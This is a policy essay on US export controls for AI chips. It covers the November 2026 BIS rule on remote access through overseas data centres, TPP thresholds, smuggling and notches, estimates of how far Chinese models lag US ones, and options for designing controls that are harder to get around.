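The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

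The rule does not redefine renting as an export. It controls the delivery of chips to the data centre that will rent them out. An exporter has to work through these steps:

1. Check the product. The rule covers chips in 3A090 and computers in 4A090, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.
2. Find out whether the chips will go into a data centre that serves companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Indirect access counts too, for example through a reseller.
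3. Add up the TPP that the data centre will provide to such companies. If it is linked to other data centres, their TPP counts as well.
4. If the total is above 12 million, apply for a licence.

The exporter needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the planned use. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

ByteDance faces a presumption of denial if it wants H200s for its own site in Malaysia. A Malaysian company that wants the same chips to rent to ByteDance gets a milder case-by-case review. Officials may have wanted this difference because a Malaysian operator can cut off ByteDance's access, but ByteDance can use the chips for the same work in both cases.

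The rule also applies after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The operator would need a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had nothing to do with the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that companies can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

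Data centres that already rented more than 12 million TPP to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The threat mainly concerns future chip deliveries, so it matters a lot to a company that has to replace its hardware every few years but less to one that plans to run its current chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect may qualify for a separate 30-day grace period.

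Commercial recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees, are exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat. The exemption matters most to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which run such systems on a huge scale. It also makes the rule harder to enforce, because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The operator therefore has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

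### Five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. So an American cloud company in Malaysia can keep receiving B300s, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence to buy one. The exemption applies only to this part of the rule, so the American company still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Alibaba from its Malaysian site.

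BIS also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and made it harder for foundries to produce chips for designers in these countries. It threatened import restrictions and stricter export controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

Restricting a list of countries pushes smuggling to countries that are not on it. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft report, told Rogelberg that smuggling networks would probably have to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. That would at least make smuggling more expensive. BIS can extend the list, but each addition creates more paperwork for honest buyers and another dispute with a friendly government.

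### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre reaches the limit with about 758 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758.

Reaching 12,000,000 TPP takes only about 214 B300s (12,000,000 ÷ 56,000), or just under three racks of 72 chips. For comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s.

A Chinese company could repeat that training run without exceeding the limit, but it would take longer. The run took 57 days on 2,048 chips and would take about five months on 757. It would take about eight months on 214 B300s, which have the same total TPP as the 757 chips, because DeepSeek trained mostly with 8-bit arithmetic and the B300's TPP reflects its much higher 4-bit speed. The limit is therefore stricter for anyone who rents new chips and doesn't use 4-bit arithmetic.

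Training the largest models would take too long on 757 H100s. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the point at which the Diffusion Rule would have started to control a model's weights.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. With a model of 70 billion weights and conversations of moderate length, 757 H100s could serve tens of thousands of people at once. BIS says it wants to prevent both the training and running of advanced models, but a control set at this level mainly prevents training.

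### Separate sites

The rule adds up computing power across linked data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that sites count as linked if a network lets them work as one, sharing hardware, spreading tasks and keeping copies of the same data. Each unlinked site has its own limit of 12 million TPP.

That line makes sense for training, since a company can't easily train one large model at ten sites without linking them. But each site can run its own copy of a finished model and answer its own users, so ten unlinked sites with 700 H100s each can serve as many people as one site with 7,000. They can also generate text for training other models, which IFP considered a growing part of AI development when it argued against the H20.

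The limit still makes renting more awkward. To rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s without a licence, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unlinked data centres. Few operators would build hundreds of small, isolated sites just for these customers, so most of the existing rental business probably has to get licences, shrink or move.

But the limit also gives operators a reason to stay just below it, since a data centre with 750 H100s for Chinese customers needs no licence and one with 760 does. Morrison Foerster already advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. This is legitimate legal advice, and Nvidia treated the thresholds for chips in the same way.

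Separating sites costs more than blowing a few fuses because it requires extra buildings, staff and network equipment. It also gives the customer a worse product for training and is harder for BIS to check. Officials could confirm from a data sheet that the A800 was below the limit, but no data sheet shows whether two buildings in Malaysia share workloads.

### What the exporter has to know

Exporters can't avoid the knowledge standard by not asking questions. The rule requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including anyone in an arms-embargoed country who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers.

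A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker and then to a data-centre operator, which rents it to a cloud company, which in turn rents it to the final customer. The operator may know only the cloud company, and Nvidia may know only that the operator is expanding. The further a company is from the final customer, the harder it is to prove that it knew who would use the chips.

The computer controls of the 1990s required exporters to judge a buyer's links to the military, which is much harder than establishing where a company has its headquarters. But exporters dealt directly with those buyers, while the new rule requires them to check their customers' customers, who may change every month.

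The duty to get a licence for later changes of use helps here, because it falls on the company that supplies and bills for the computing power, which knows much more about its customers than Nvidia does. But that company is in another country, so if it breaks the rule, the strongest penalty BIS can easily impose is to stop future deliveries. This should work well on large operators, which always want the next generation of chips, but it will work less well on a small company that intends to close after a few profitable years.

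### Data centres in the United States

The rule does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in the United States, because it relies on BIS licensing exports. Nvidia exports nothing when it sends chips to a data centre in Virginia, and under the 2009 opinion, renting those chips to a customer in Beijing is not an export either. Wiley writes that the new rule narrows that opinion without overturning it.

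The American share is small, at 13%, perhaps because Chinese companies avoid renting there. Rogelberg reports the Carnegie Endowment's view that they prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. Some of ByteDance's American rentals may be unrelated to its AI laboratories, since the company still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business.

That share may grow as renting elsewhere becomes harder. If the rule moved Chinese customers from Malaysia to Virginia, the result would be odd but not necessarily a failure, because American officials could see more of what they do and cut them off more quickly. But the customers could still train large models, which the rule is supposed to prevent.

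Congress could close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control the cloud service instead of the delivery of chips. The Carnegie Endowment notes that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of such broad authority, and that lawmakers would first have to settle what counts as an export when the product is a cloud service.

### Reactions

John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule, saying in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Six months earlier, the same administration had cleared Chinese companies to buy up to 750,000 H200s, though those are no longer Nvidia's most advanced chips.

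Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and owning them. He called remote access "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. He has a point about the history, since BIS had confirmed twice that renting was legal and left it legal when it introduced the headquarters test. Renting works as well as owning for training a model, but the owner of a rented chip can switch it off.

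Singapore and Malaysia had already taken steps before the rule made it harder for their companies to buy chips. In February 2025, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips. Both countries are still on the new list, and their data-centre companies are now at a disadvantage to American competitors in their home markets.

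SemiAnalysis apparently does not expect the rule to end the rental business. According to Rogelberg, it predicted in a report published two weeks after the rule took effect that large Chinese cloud companies would double their leased overseas data-centre capacity between 2026 and 2029. The ServerNews figures from October implied that remote access would nearly triple by the end of 2027. Because one forecast covers leased capacity and the other covers remote access, the slower growth in the SemiAnalysis forecast is only weak evidence that the rule is working.

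Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster recommends that they focus their comments on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

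## Whether chip controls can hold over time

The November 2026 rule makes renting harder, and Chinese companies will probably look for another route, as they did after every earlier rule. Sceptics take this as evidence that chip controls can't last. Supporters reply that China still has far fewer AI chips than the United States. Both can be right, because people mean at least three things when they say that a control "holds":

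- No close substitute: buyers can't find another product or service that gives them most of what the restricted chip gave.
- Less computing power: the restricted country gets less computing power in total than it would have had without the control.
- Weaker models: the country's best AI models stay behind the world's best.

A control can fail to prevent substitutes and still reduce a country's computing power. Within weeks of the October 2023 rule, Nvidia revealed the H20, which generated answers about as well as the H100 when memory was the limit. But companies training models got only about 37% as much processing performance per dollar from H20s as from H800s.

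A country with less computing power can also have good models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, while the United States kept far more chips, and better ones. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but well behind in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Of all the AI computing power delivered since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

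### Hunyuan-Large and the sceptical case

*Whack-a-Chip* is the fullest statement of the sceptical view. Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, base their case on Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024. Like DeepSeek-V3, it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights (52 billion) for each token. It matched the best open models of the time on several tests.

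Tencent published the training code along with the model, and wrote in the accompanying README file that it had used H20s. Gupta and colleagues then checked how much they could have worked out from code alone, by ruling out chips step by step:

1. The code uses NCCL, a library for exchanging data between chips that runs only on Nvidia products. That rules out AMD.
2. It uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia has supported since its Ampere generation of 2020. That rules out the V100 and everything older.
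3. It turns on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets chips exchange data without going through a server's main processor. Nvidia offers this only on data-centre chips, which rules out gaming cards such as the RTX 4090.

The remaining candidates are a handful of modern data-centre chips, including the A100 and H100. The chip used can't be identified from the code, so the only evidence that Tencent used H20s is the company's own statement. Tencent had a reason to name a legal chip even if it had used a restricted one. But it had reported using A100s for an image model earlier that year, and the team behind a Tencent video-game model reported using H100s, so the company doesn't seem to have routinely hidden its use of restricted chips.

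Gupta and colleagues call U.S. chip controls "leaky proxies" and conclude that better software has reduced the advantage the United States gained from them. They expect tighter limits to fail too, because Chinese companies stockpile chips before each new rule, Nvidia sells new chips just below the threshold, and Huawei's chips are improving. They would rather the government identify the most harmful uses of AI, then train models for those uses on restricted hardware to see what China could achieve.

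Gupta and colleagues understate the strength of the controls when they write that the H20 has three quarters of the H100's performance, which would let a buyer replace one H100 with 1.3 H20s. For the 16-bit arithmetic used in training, it takes 6.7 H20s to match one H100.

### From one strong model to futile controls

Even if Tencent used only H20s, that wouldn't show that the controls are futile, because the methods that Gupta and colleagues describe are available to everyone. Google introduced bfloat16, and Microsoft wrote DeepSpeed, the library that Tencent used to spread the model over many chips. If a new method doubles what every chip can do, a company with 100,000 chips still has five times as much computing power as a company with 20,000.

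Some methods, however, help mainly the owners of weaker chips, such as DeepSeek's workarounds for the slow links between H800 chips. Efficiency also matters a great deal if a control is meant to keep a country from a fixed capability, like a model that can plan a particular kind of cyberattack. Each improvement in software then lowers the number of chips the country needs, whatever its rivals have. *Whack-a-Chip* is therefore more convincing against such controls than against those meant to preserve a lead.

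A single model is also very weak evidence of a country's total computing power, because training one takes only a small part of it. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, so Hunyuan-Large, with 52 billion active weights, needed roughly 312 billion per token. If Tencent had 10,000 H20s, about 1% of those Nvidia sold in 2024, and ran them at 40% of their peak speed, it could process a trillion tokens in about six days and ten trillion in two months. Chinese companies could have lost nine tenths of their H20s and still trained several models like this one. They would have had to give up other things, such as experiments, larger models and the capacity to serve customers, but Tencent's code would not show those losses.

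### How a fixed threshold tightens

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT compared Nvidia's best chip with the best one it could legally export. By 2025, Nvidia's best chip was the B300, with a TPP of 56,000.

| Rules | Best exportable Nvidia chip | TPP | B300's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 thresholds | H800 | 15,832 | 3.54 times |
| 2025 thresholds | H20 | 2,368 | 23.6 times |
| After approval of the H200 | H200 | 15,832 | 3.54 times |

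The number 3.54 appears twice because the H800 and the H200 have the same TPP. It is probably too high for the 2022 rule, because Nvidia stopped designing chips for that rule once BIS had replaced it, so the comparison is between a 2025 chip and a 2023 chip. If the rule had stayed in force, Nvidia could have sold China a B300 with slower links, and there would have been no gap in TPP.

The 2025 thresholds, which BIS had introduced in October 2023, did cap processing performance. A cap like this tightens by itself as chips improve. With 16-bit performance doubling every 1.43 years, a threshold set at the level of today's best chip leaves the following gap after *t* years:

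gap = 2^(*t* ÷ 1.43)

After three years, that is 2^2.1, or about 4.3. Memory bandwidth improves more slowly, doubling about every 3.35 years, so a fixed limit on it would also tighten more slowly.

| Years after the threshold | Gap in processing performance | Gap in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 4.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 11.3 times | 2.8 times |

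If a threshold is set below the best chip, there is a gap from the start, and the later gap can be estimated by multiplying the initial one by the figure in the table. In October 2023 the H100 had 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, so the estimated gap two years later is 6.7 × 2.6, or about 17 times. The B300's actual advantage over the H20 is 15 times at 8-bit precision and 23.6 times by TPP, so the estimate was about right.

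But the gap in computing power between two countries can be smaller than the gap between their chips, because buyers can make up for weaker chips with more of them, and weaker chips are cheaper. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a dollar spent on B300s bought 5.16 times as much TPP as a dollar spent on H20s, and 2.57 times as much as a dollar spent on H200s. That is still a large disadvantage, but far smaller than the 23.6-fold gap between individual chips.

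They also assume that nobody outside US control sells a comparable chip. For a Chinese company that can get Huawei's Ascend 910C, the gap to the B300 is 4.4 times, not 23.6, and a company that rents B300s in Malaysia has no gap. The formula also works only while officials keep the threshold fixed. In the 1990s they repeatedly raised the limit on supercomputers, and in January 2026 they reversed more than two years of tightening by opening the way for H200 exports.

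### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates in months of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones mostly fall between four and nine. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI capability, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months.

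Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks a slightly different gap, between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. In July 2026 it estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at cyberattacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that this estimate has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, did about as well on three new tests as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

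Estimates in per cent make China look much closer to the US. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had found a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

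The two kinds of estimate can describe the same gap. If the best American model scores 80 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 77.6, the Chinese score is 3% lower. If the top score rises by four points a year, the Chinese model is also about seven months behind. Percentages also depend heavily on the test. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on official tests of cyberattack ability in July, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models.

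The newest ranking shows the gap widening. On December 8, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best American one scored 65. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) puts the gap in January at four points. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model must complete by itself. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the top American score rose by seven points and the top Chinese score by one.

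AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts an American lead of only three to six months, even if the United States has five times China's computing power. It attributes the short lead mainly to American chips being spread over many companies. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI had 5% to 10%, so China could come close to its American rivals if it concentrated its chips in one project.

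Fast growth also keeps the lag short. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If total computing power grows at the same rate, a country with a fifth as much is as far behind as it takes to grow fivefold:

log 5 ÷ log 2.5 = 1.8 years.

Methods improve as well. If they make each chip three times as useful every year, and both countries learn them at the same time, effective computing power grows 7.5-fold a year and the lag shrinks to

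log 5 ÷ log 7.5 = 0.8 years,

or about ten months. The factor of three is an assumption, but the calculation shows why even a large shortage of chips may cost less than a year. With the same growth, doubling the gap in computing power would add only about four months.

### Chip shortages and the missing comparison

Chinese developers report that they don't have enough chips. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers for Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026). In October its customers complained that they reached their usage limits after a few complex tasks. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes how research and paying customers compete for the same chips at companies like Moonshot, so a successful model becomes an expensive burden. Moonshot had already turned away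 business partners in 2024 because it lacked computing power.

US controls are only one cause of these shortages. Huxiu reports that Chinese models processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as six months earlier. Few suppliers could have kept up with that growth under any rules. The Chinese government also made the shortage worse by keeping about 600,000 H200s out of the mainland. Together, those chips have about two thirds of the processing performance that Epoch AI expected from Huawei's output for the year.

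The lag between Chinese and US models is no better a measure of what the controls achieved. Judging their effect would require knowing what the lag would have been if China could buy chips freely, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rule, so it also doesn't show whether the lag grew when the controls began.

Factors other than chip controls also affect the lag. Brookings attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories partly to a lack of capital, especially at start-ups. Even without controls, some laboratories couldn't have afforded many more chips. Chinese companies have also trained their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this as a way of making up for a large and growing deficit in computing power. Distillation makes the lag shorter than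 the chips alone would allow. But it could also keep a lag in place without controls, since a company that learns mainly from a rival's finished models tends to stay behind that rival.

These causes won't get easier to separate. In November 2026, the US government restricted remote access while American AI companies were making distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two changes as part of the same pressure on Chinese AI companies. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either or both could be the reason. Controls also take time to have an effect, because buyers keep the chips they already own, as DeepSeek did with its H800s.

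There is better evidence that the controls reduced China's total computing power. Customers in China accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue while the first rule was in force. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, licensed sales to China made up 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one includes gaming cards. Beijing also caused much of the recent shortfall, and smuggling and renting made up for part of the loss. Still, Chinese companies would very likely have bought more from Nvidia if both governments had let them.

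### Lost sales and research budgets

Opponents of the controls argue that research keeps American chipmakers ahead, and that lost sales leave them with less money for it. Del Sozzo and colleagues give this some support, concluding from economic history that a country is more likely to keep its lead by investing in new technology than by restricting exports.

The sales that Nvidia loses to chip controls have become small relative to its revenue. After the H20 ban, it expected to lose $8 billion in sales in one quarter, which would have paid for $800 million of research if it spends a tenth of its revenue on research. But in the quarter ending in October 2026, it earned $107.6 billion from data-centre products, with hardly any of that coming from China.

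Lost sales in China also don't reduce revenue if someone else buys the same chips, and IFP applied its point about scarce manufacturing capacity to both the H20 and the B30A. It added that Chinese cloud companies with good chips could take customers from American ones, which would then buy fewer chips. The argument about research budgets is stronger for a chip that only China wants, such as the H20, and will become stronger in general if supply ever catches up with demand.

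### Whether controls build a Chinese chip industry

A more serious objection is that controls create the competitor they are supposed to hold back. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which can then spend more on developing better chips. The Cipher Brief accepts that the controls bought time but argues that they also produced a separate Chinese industry "totally independent of Western influence". That overstates its independence, since many of Huawei's Ascend chips contain dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. But the controls do give Chinese companies a reason to switch to Huawei, and every company that rewrites its software for Huawei's chips makes it easier for the next one to switch.

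Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese chips are not catching up. According to an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the gap could widen. Beijing has also restricted purchases of American chips that Washington was willing to sell, so selling more would not necessarily have kept China dependent on them. But Beijing might have been more willing to buy if the United States had never cut off supplies.

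Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates the future ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese companies, including what they rent, under two scenarios. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies rent through large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, the United States stops most renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
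|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By these estimates, strict controls would not leave the United States worse off by 2030, even if critics are right that they speed up Chinese chip production while loose controls keep it slow. The United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy, and strict controls would give it a larger lead in 2027. Strict controls could still hurt the United States in the 2030s, because in that case China would have a stronger chip industry than it would under loose controls.

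### Textile machines and the value of delay

Technology also spreads eventually, whatever governments do. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery and the knowledge behind it during the first industrial revolution. Rival industries developed in the United States and continental Europe anyway, and Britain dropped the restrictions in the mid-nineteenth century. Del Sozzo and colleagues see little evidence, then or now, that a performance gap created by export controls lasts long.

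The comparison is weaker for the machines that make AI chips. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, carried much of the necessary knowledge to America in his head and had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Nobody can rebuild an advanced lithography machine from memory, and its maker depends on many specialised suppliers. Slater's mill also opened 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the spinning machine it used. The British restrictions may have had little to do with that delay, but the delay shows that technology can take decades to spread.

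Some supporters of the controls think they need to hold for only a few years. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to change the balance of power among nations, and that the time to set the terms of the competition is limited. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from stricter controls, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

How much a short delay matters depends on what happens when AI systems begin to do most of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Suppose the leading country is seven months ahead and its research doubles in speed when its models reach a certain level. By the time its rival reaches that level seven months later, the leader has made as much further progress as it would once have made in 14 months. The lag is still seven months, but the difference in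 ability is twice as large. If that difference is enough to win a conflict or keep the rival from catching up, even a short delay could matter a great deal.

Jensen Huang, whom Rhodium Group places on the other side of this debate, sees self-improvement as a normal step in AI development. On this view, a few months' lead would bring no lasting advantage, and tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips. In Rhodium Group's stricter scenario, enforcement doubles the computing gap in 2027 from six times to 12 times. By the rough calculation above, that would put Chinese models about four months further behind once the change had taken full effect. If Huang is right, the main benefit of those four months would be the sales American companies make in that time. Anthropic also sees a safety benefit, because American developers could take longer to make their most powerful models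 safe if China also slows down.

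## How to design a control that is harder to get around

The wording of a rule strongly affects how much delay it causes. Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 to comply with different US limits, and the A800 kept all of the original chip's processing performance while the H20 kept only 15%. No rule blocks every route, and buyers usually turn to another when one is closed.

### Rules about the chip and rules about the buyer

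A specification-based control depends on facts known before the first sale. Nvidia can calculate a chip's TPP once, and the result applies to every unit. An end-user control requires the seller to find out who the buyer is, who owns it and, since November 2026, who will rent from it, all of which can change after delivery.

Checking a specification therefore takes very little work. One calculation covered all of the roughly one million H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024. Under an end-user control, exporters, server makers and data centres have to repeat their checks for every customer, and BIS needs people abroad who can verify customers' answers.

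Companies usually get around a specification legally and in public. Server makers advertised the A800, so BIS could read its properties in a brochure but could not punish anyone for selling it. Getting around an end-user control usually means hiding the buyer or the destination, which is a crime, but officials have to discover it before they can punish anyone.

Both approaches block some legitimate trade. The chip thresholds stop a hospital in Shanghai from buying H100s to analyse medical scans, just as they stop a weapons laboratory. The headquarters test doesn't restrict a hospital in Kuala Lumpur unless it has a Chinese parent. But exporters can't always tell honest buyers from front companies, and in November 2026 BIS responded by requiring licences for exports to whole countries, which affects Malaysian companies with no Chinese customers.

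A fixed limit on processing performance also becomes outdated quickly, because the performance of the best chips grows by about 60% a year. For example, the 12 million TPP limit on rentals allows 757 H100s but only 214 of the newer B300s. A control based on a company's nationality does not depend on chip performance, although owners can restructure the company on paper. In practice, BIS's end-user controls also become outdated, because they apply only to chips above the thresholds in 3A090.

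### Smuggling as a sign that a definition works

One argument for the October 2023 thresholds is that they finally covered the right chips. According to reporting that Allen cites, there was practically no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were legal. After BIS banned them, smugglers brought an estimated 140,000 chips into China in a year. Few buyers would pay a smuggler's markup and risk losing the goods if they could legally buy a chip that was nearly as good. Large-scale smuggling therefore shows that the thresholds left no close legal substitute, and it is a problem the government can address through prosecution.

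This is convincing for training but not for running models. Even if all 140,000 smuggled chips were H100s, the million H20s that Nvidia sold legally that year had 8.5 times as much total memory bandwidth (1,000,000 × 4,000 GB/s against 140,000 × 3,350 GB/s). Companies that mainly wanted to run models therefore had little reason to buy smuggled chips. Those that wanted to train models could also rent chips abroad, which was still legal, so the amount of smuggling is a poor measure of how much the thresholds restricted them.

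### Notches

Economists use the word "notch" for a cutoff at which a tiny change in a product causes a large change in its tax or legal status. The US Gas Guzzler Tax, for example, is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more and $1,000 for one rated just below, and it rises in steps to $7,700 as ratings fall. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found an unusual number of cars just on the lower-tax side of the steps, because manufacturers had fine-tuned the ratings. This saved the companies hundreds of dollars or more per car while saving drivers almost no fuel.

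The October 2023 rule set thresholds at a TPP of 1,600, 2,400 and 4,800. Nvidia soon had a chip just below each one: the L2, the H20 and the RTX 4090D.

Japanese cars are an even closer parallel to the H20. Japan let heavier cars meet a weaker fuel-economy standard, and Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, estimated that carmakers had made about a tenth of the vehicles heavier in response. Nvidia benefited from die area in the same way. It kept the H100's large die in the H20, which lowered the chip's performance density.

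A graduated rule would remove the sharp thresholds. Suppose the government charged an export fee that rose evenly from zero at a TPP of 2,400 to 100% of the chip's price at 15,832, the H100's TPP. Every additional 134 TPP would add one percentage point to the fee. The fee on a chip slightly above 2,400 would be almost the same as on one slightly below, so Nvidia would have no reason to design chips to stay just under that level.

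But a fee does not keep a chip from a buyer who is willing to pay it, and a government that wants AI for its military may pay a lot. The US Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. BIS could instead base the quantity a company may sell, or the length of the review, on the chip's performance. Even a perfectly smooth rule would not restrict aspects of performance that it doesn't measure. Under a graduated rule based on TPP, for example, Nvidia would still have kept the H20's memory at full speed.

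### Which properties to test

The A800 and H800 escaped the 2022 rule because it covered only chips that met two conditions. If either one had been enough, their processing performance alone would have required a licence. But the drafters had a reason to require both, since a rule requiring only one would also have caught Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which went on sale the month the rule was issued. BIS faced the same problem in 2023 and wrote a partial exemption for such cards, and Nvidia made the RTX 4090D to fit it.

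Joining tests with "or" also helps only if they cover what buyers value. The H20 stayed under every threshold in the 2023 rule because none of them limited memory bandwidth. If BIS had adopted the memory test that IFP later proposed and set the limit at 2,000 gigabytes per second, Nvidia could still have sold an H20 with slower memory. But with the 70-billion-weight model used earlier, that chip would have generated at most about 29 tokens per second instead of 57, so a buyer would have needed twice as many chips for the same work.

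BIS considered adding memory to its computer formula in 2006 but decided it was too hard to define. Its January 2026 rule includes a detailed definition of memory bandwidth, which removes that obstacle. The remaining drawback is that a bandwidth limit would also affect products outside AI. Scientific simulations need fast memory too, and Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card already reaches about 1,800 gigabytes per second, so its successor would probably need an exemption.

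### How far below the best chip

A wide margin makes notches less harmful, because a chip just below a low limit is a poor substitute. In the earlier example, where chips spend 10% of each step communicating, the A800's slower links made training 5% slower. If BIS had set its limit low enough to force Nvidia to cut link speed to a third of the original, training would have been 20% slower.

Buyers respond to a wide margin by using more chips or by turning to a domestic maker. The limit should therefore take domestic chips into account, as Goodman and colleagues argued when they set a lower bound for computer controls. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,700, more than five times the 2,400 that in practice capped unrestricted sales of single-die data-centre chips to China under the 2023 rule. By their standard, the limit is far too low. But they looked at the best computer a country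 could get, and for AI the number of chips matters as much. The limit will keep reducing China's computing power until Huawei can make enough chips, after which it will mostly reduce American companies' sales.

A low limit also affects more ordinary products every year, which is one reason to index it to the best chip on the market. BIS could, for example, set it at 15% of that chip's TPP, which is roughly the ratio of the H20's TPP to the H100's. Officials would no longer have to guess when to raise the limit, as they did in 2002, when they relied on an industry forecast of computers that hardly anyone was building. Exporters and buyers in third countries would know which products would be exempt from the control next year.

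A limit indexed to the best chip's performance needs a good measure of that performance, though. The B300's total processing performance (TPP) is 56,000 by its 4-bit speed and 36,000 by its 8-bit speed, so a 15% limit could be 8,400 or 5,400. If the limit used the 4-bit figure, Nvidia could raise it by adding fast 4-bit arithmetic to its best chip.

An indexed limit should rise with the best chips if the aim is to keep China a fixed distance behind, but it has to fall as software improves if the aim is to keep China from building a particular dangerous model. If better methods each year halve the computing power that model needs, a limit of 4,800 has to fall to 600 within three years, which would cover a great many ordinary graphics cards.

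Governments seldom write such formulas into law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The computing power used for leading models has doubled about every six months, but the act has no formula for adjusting that threshold.

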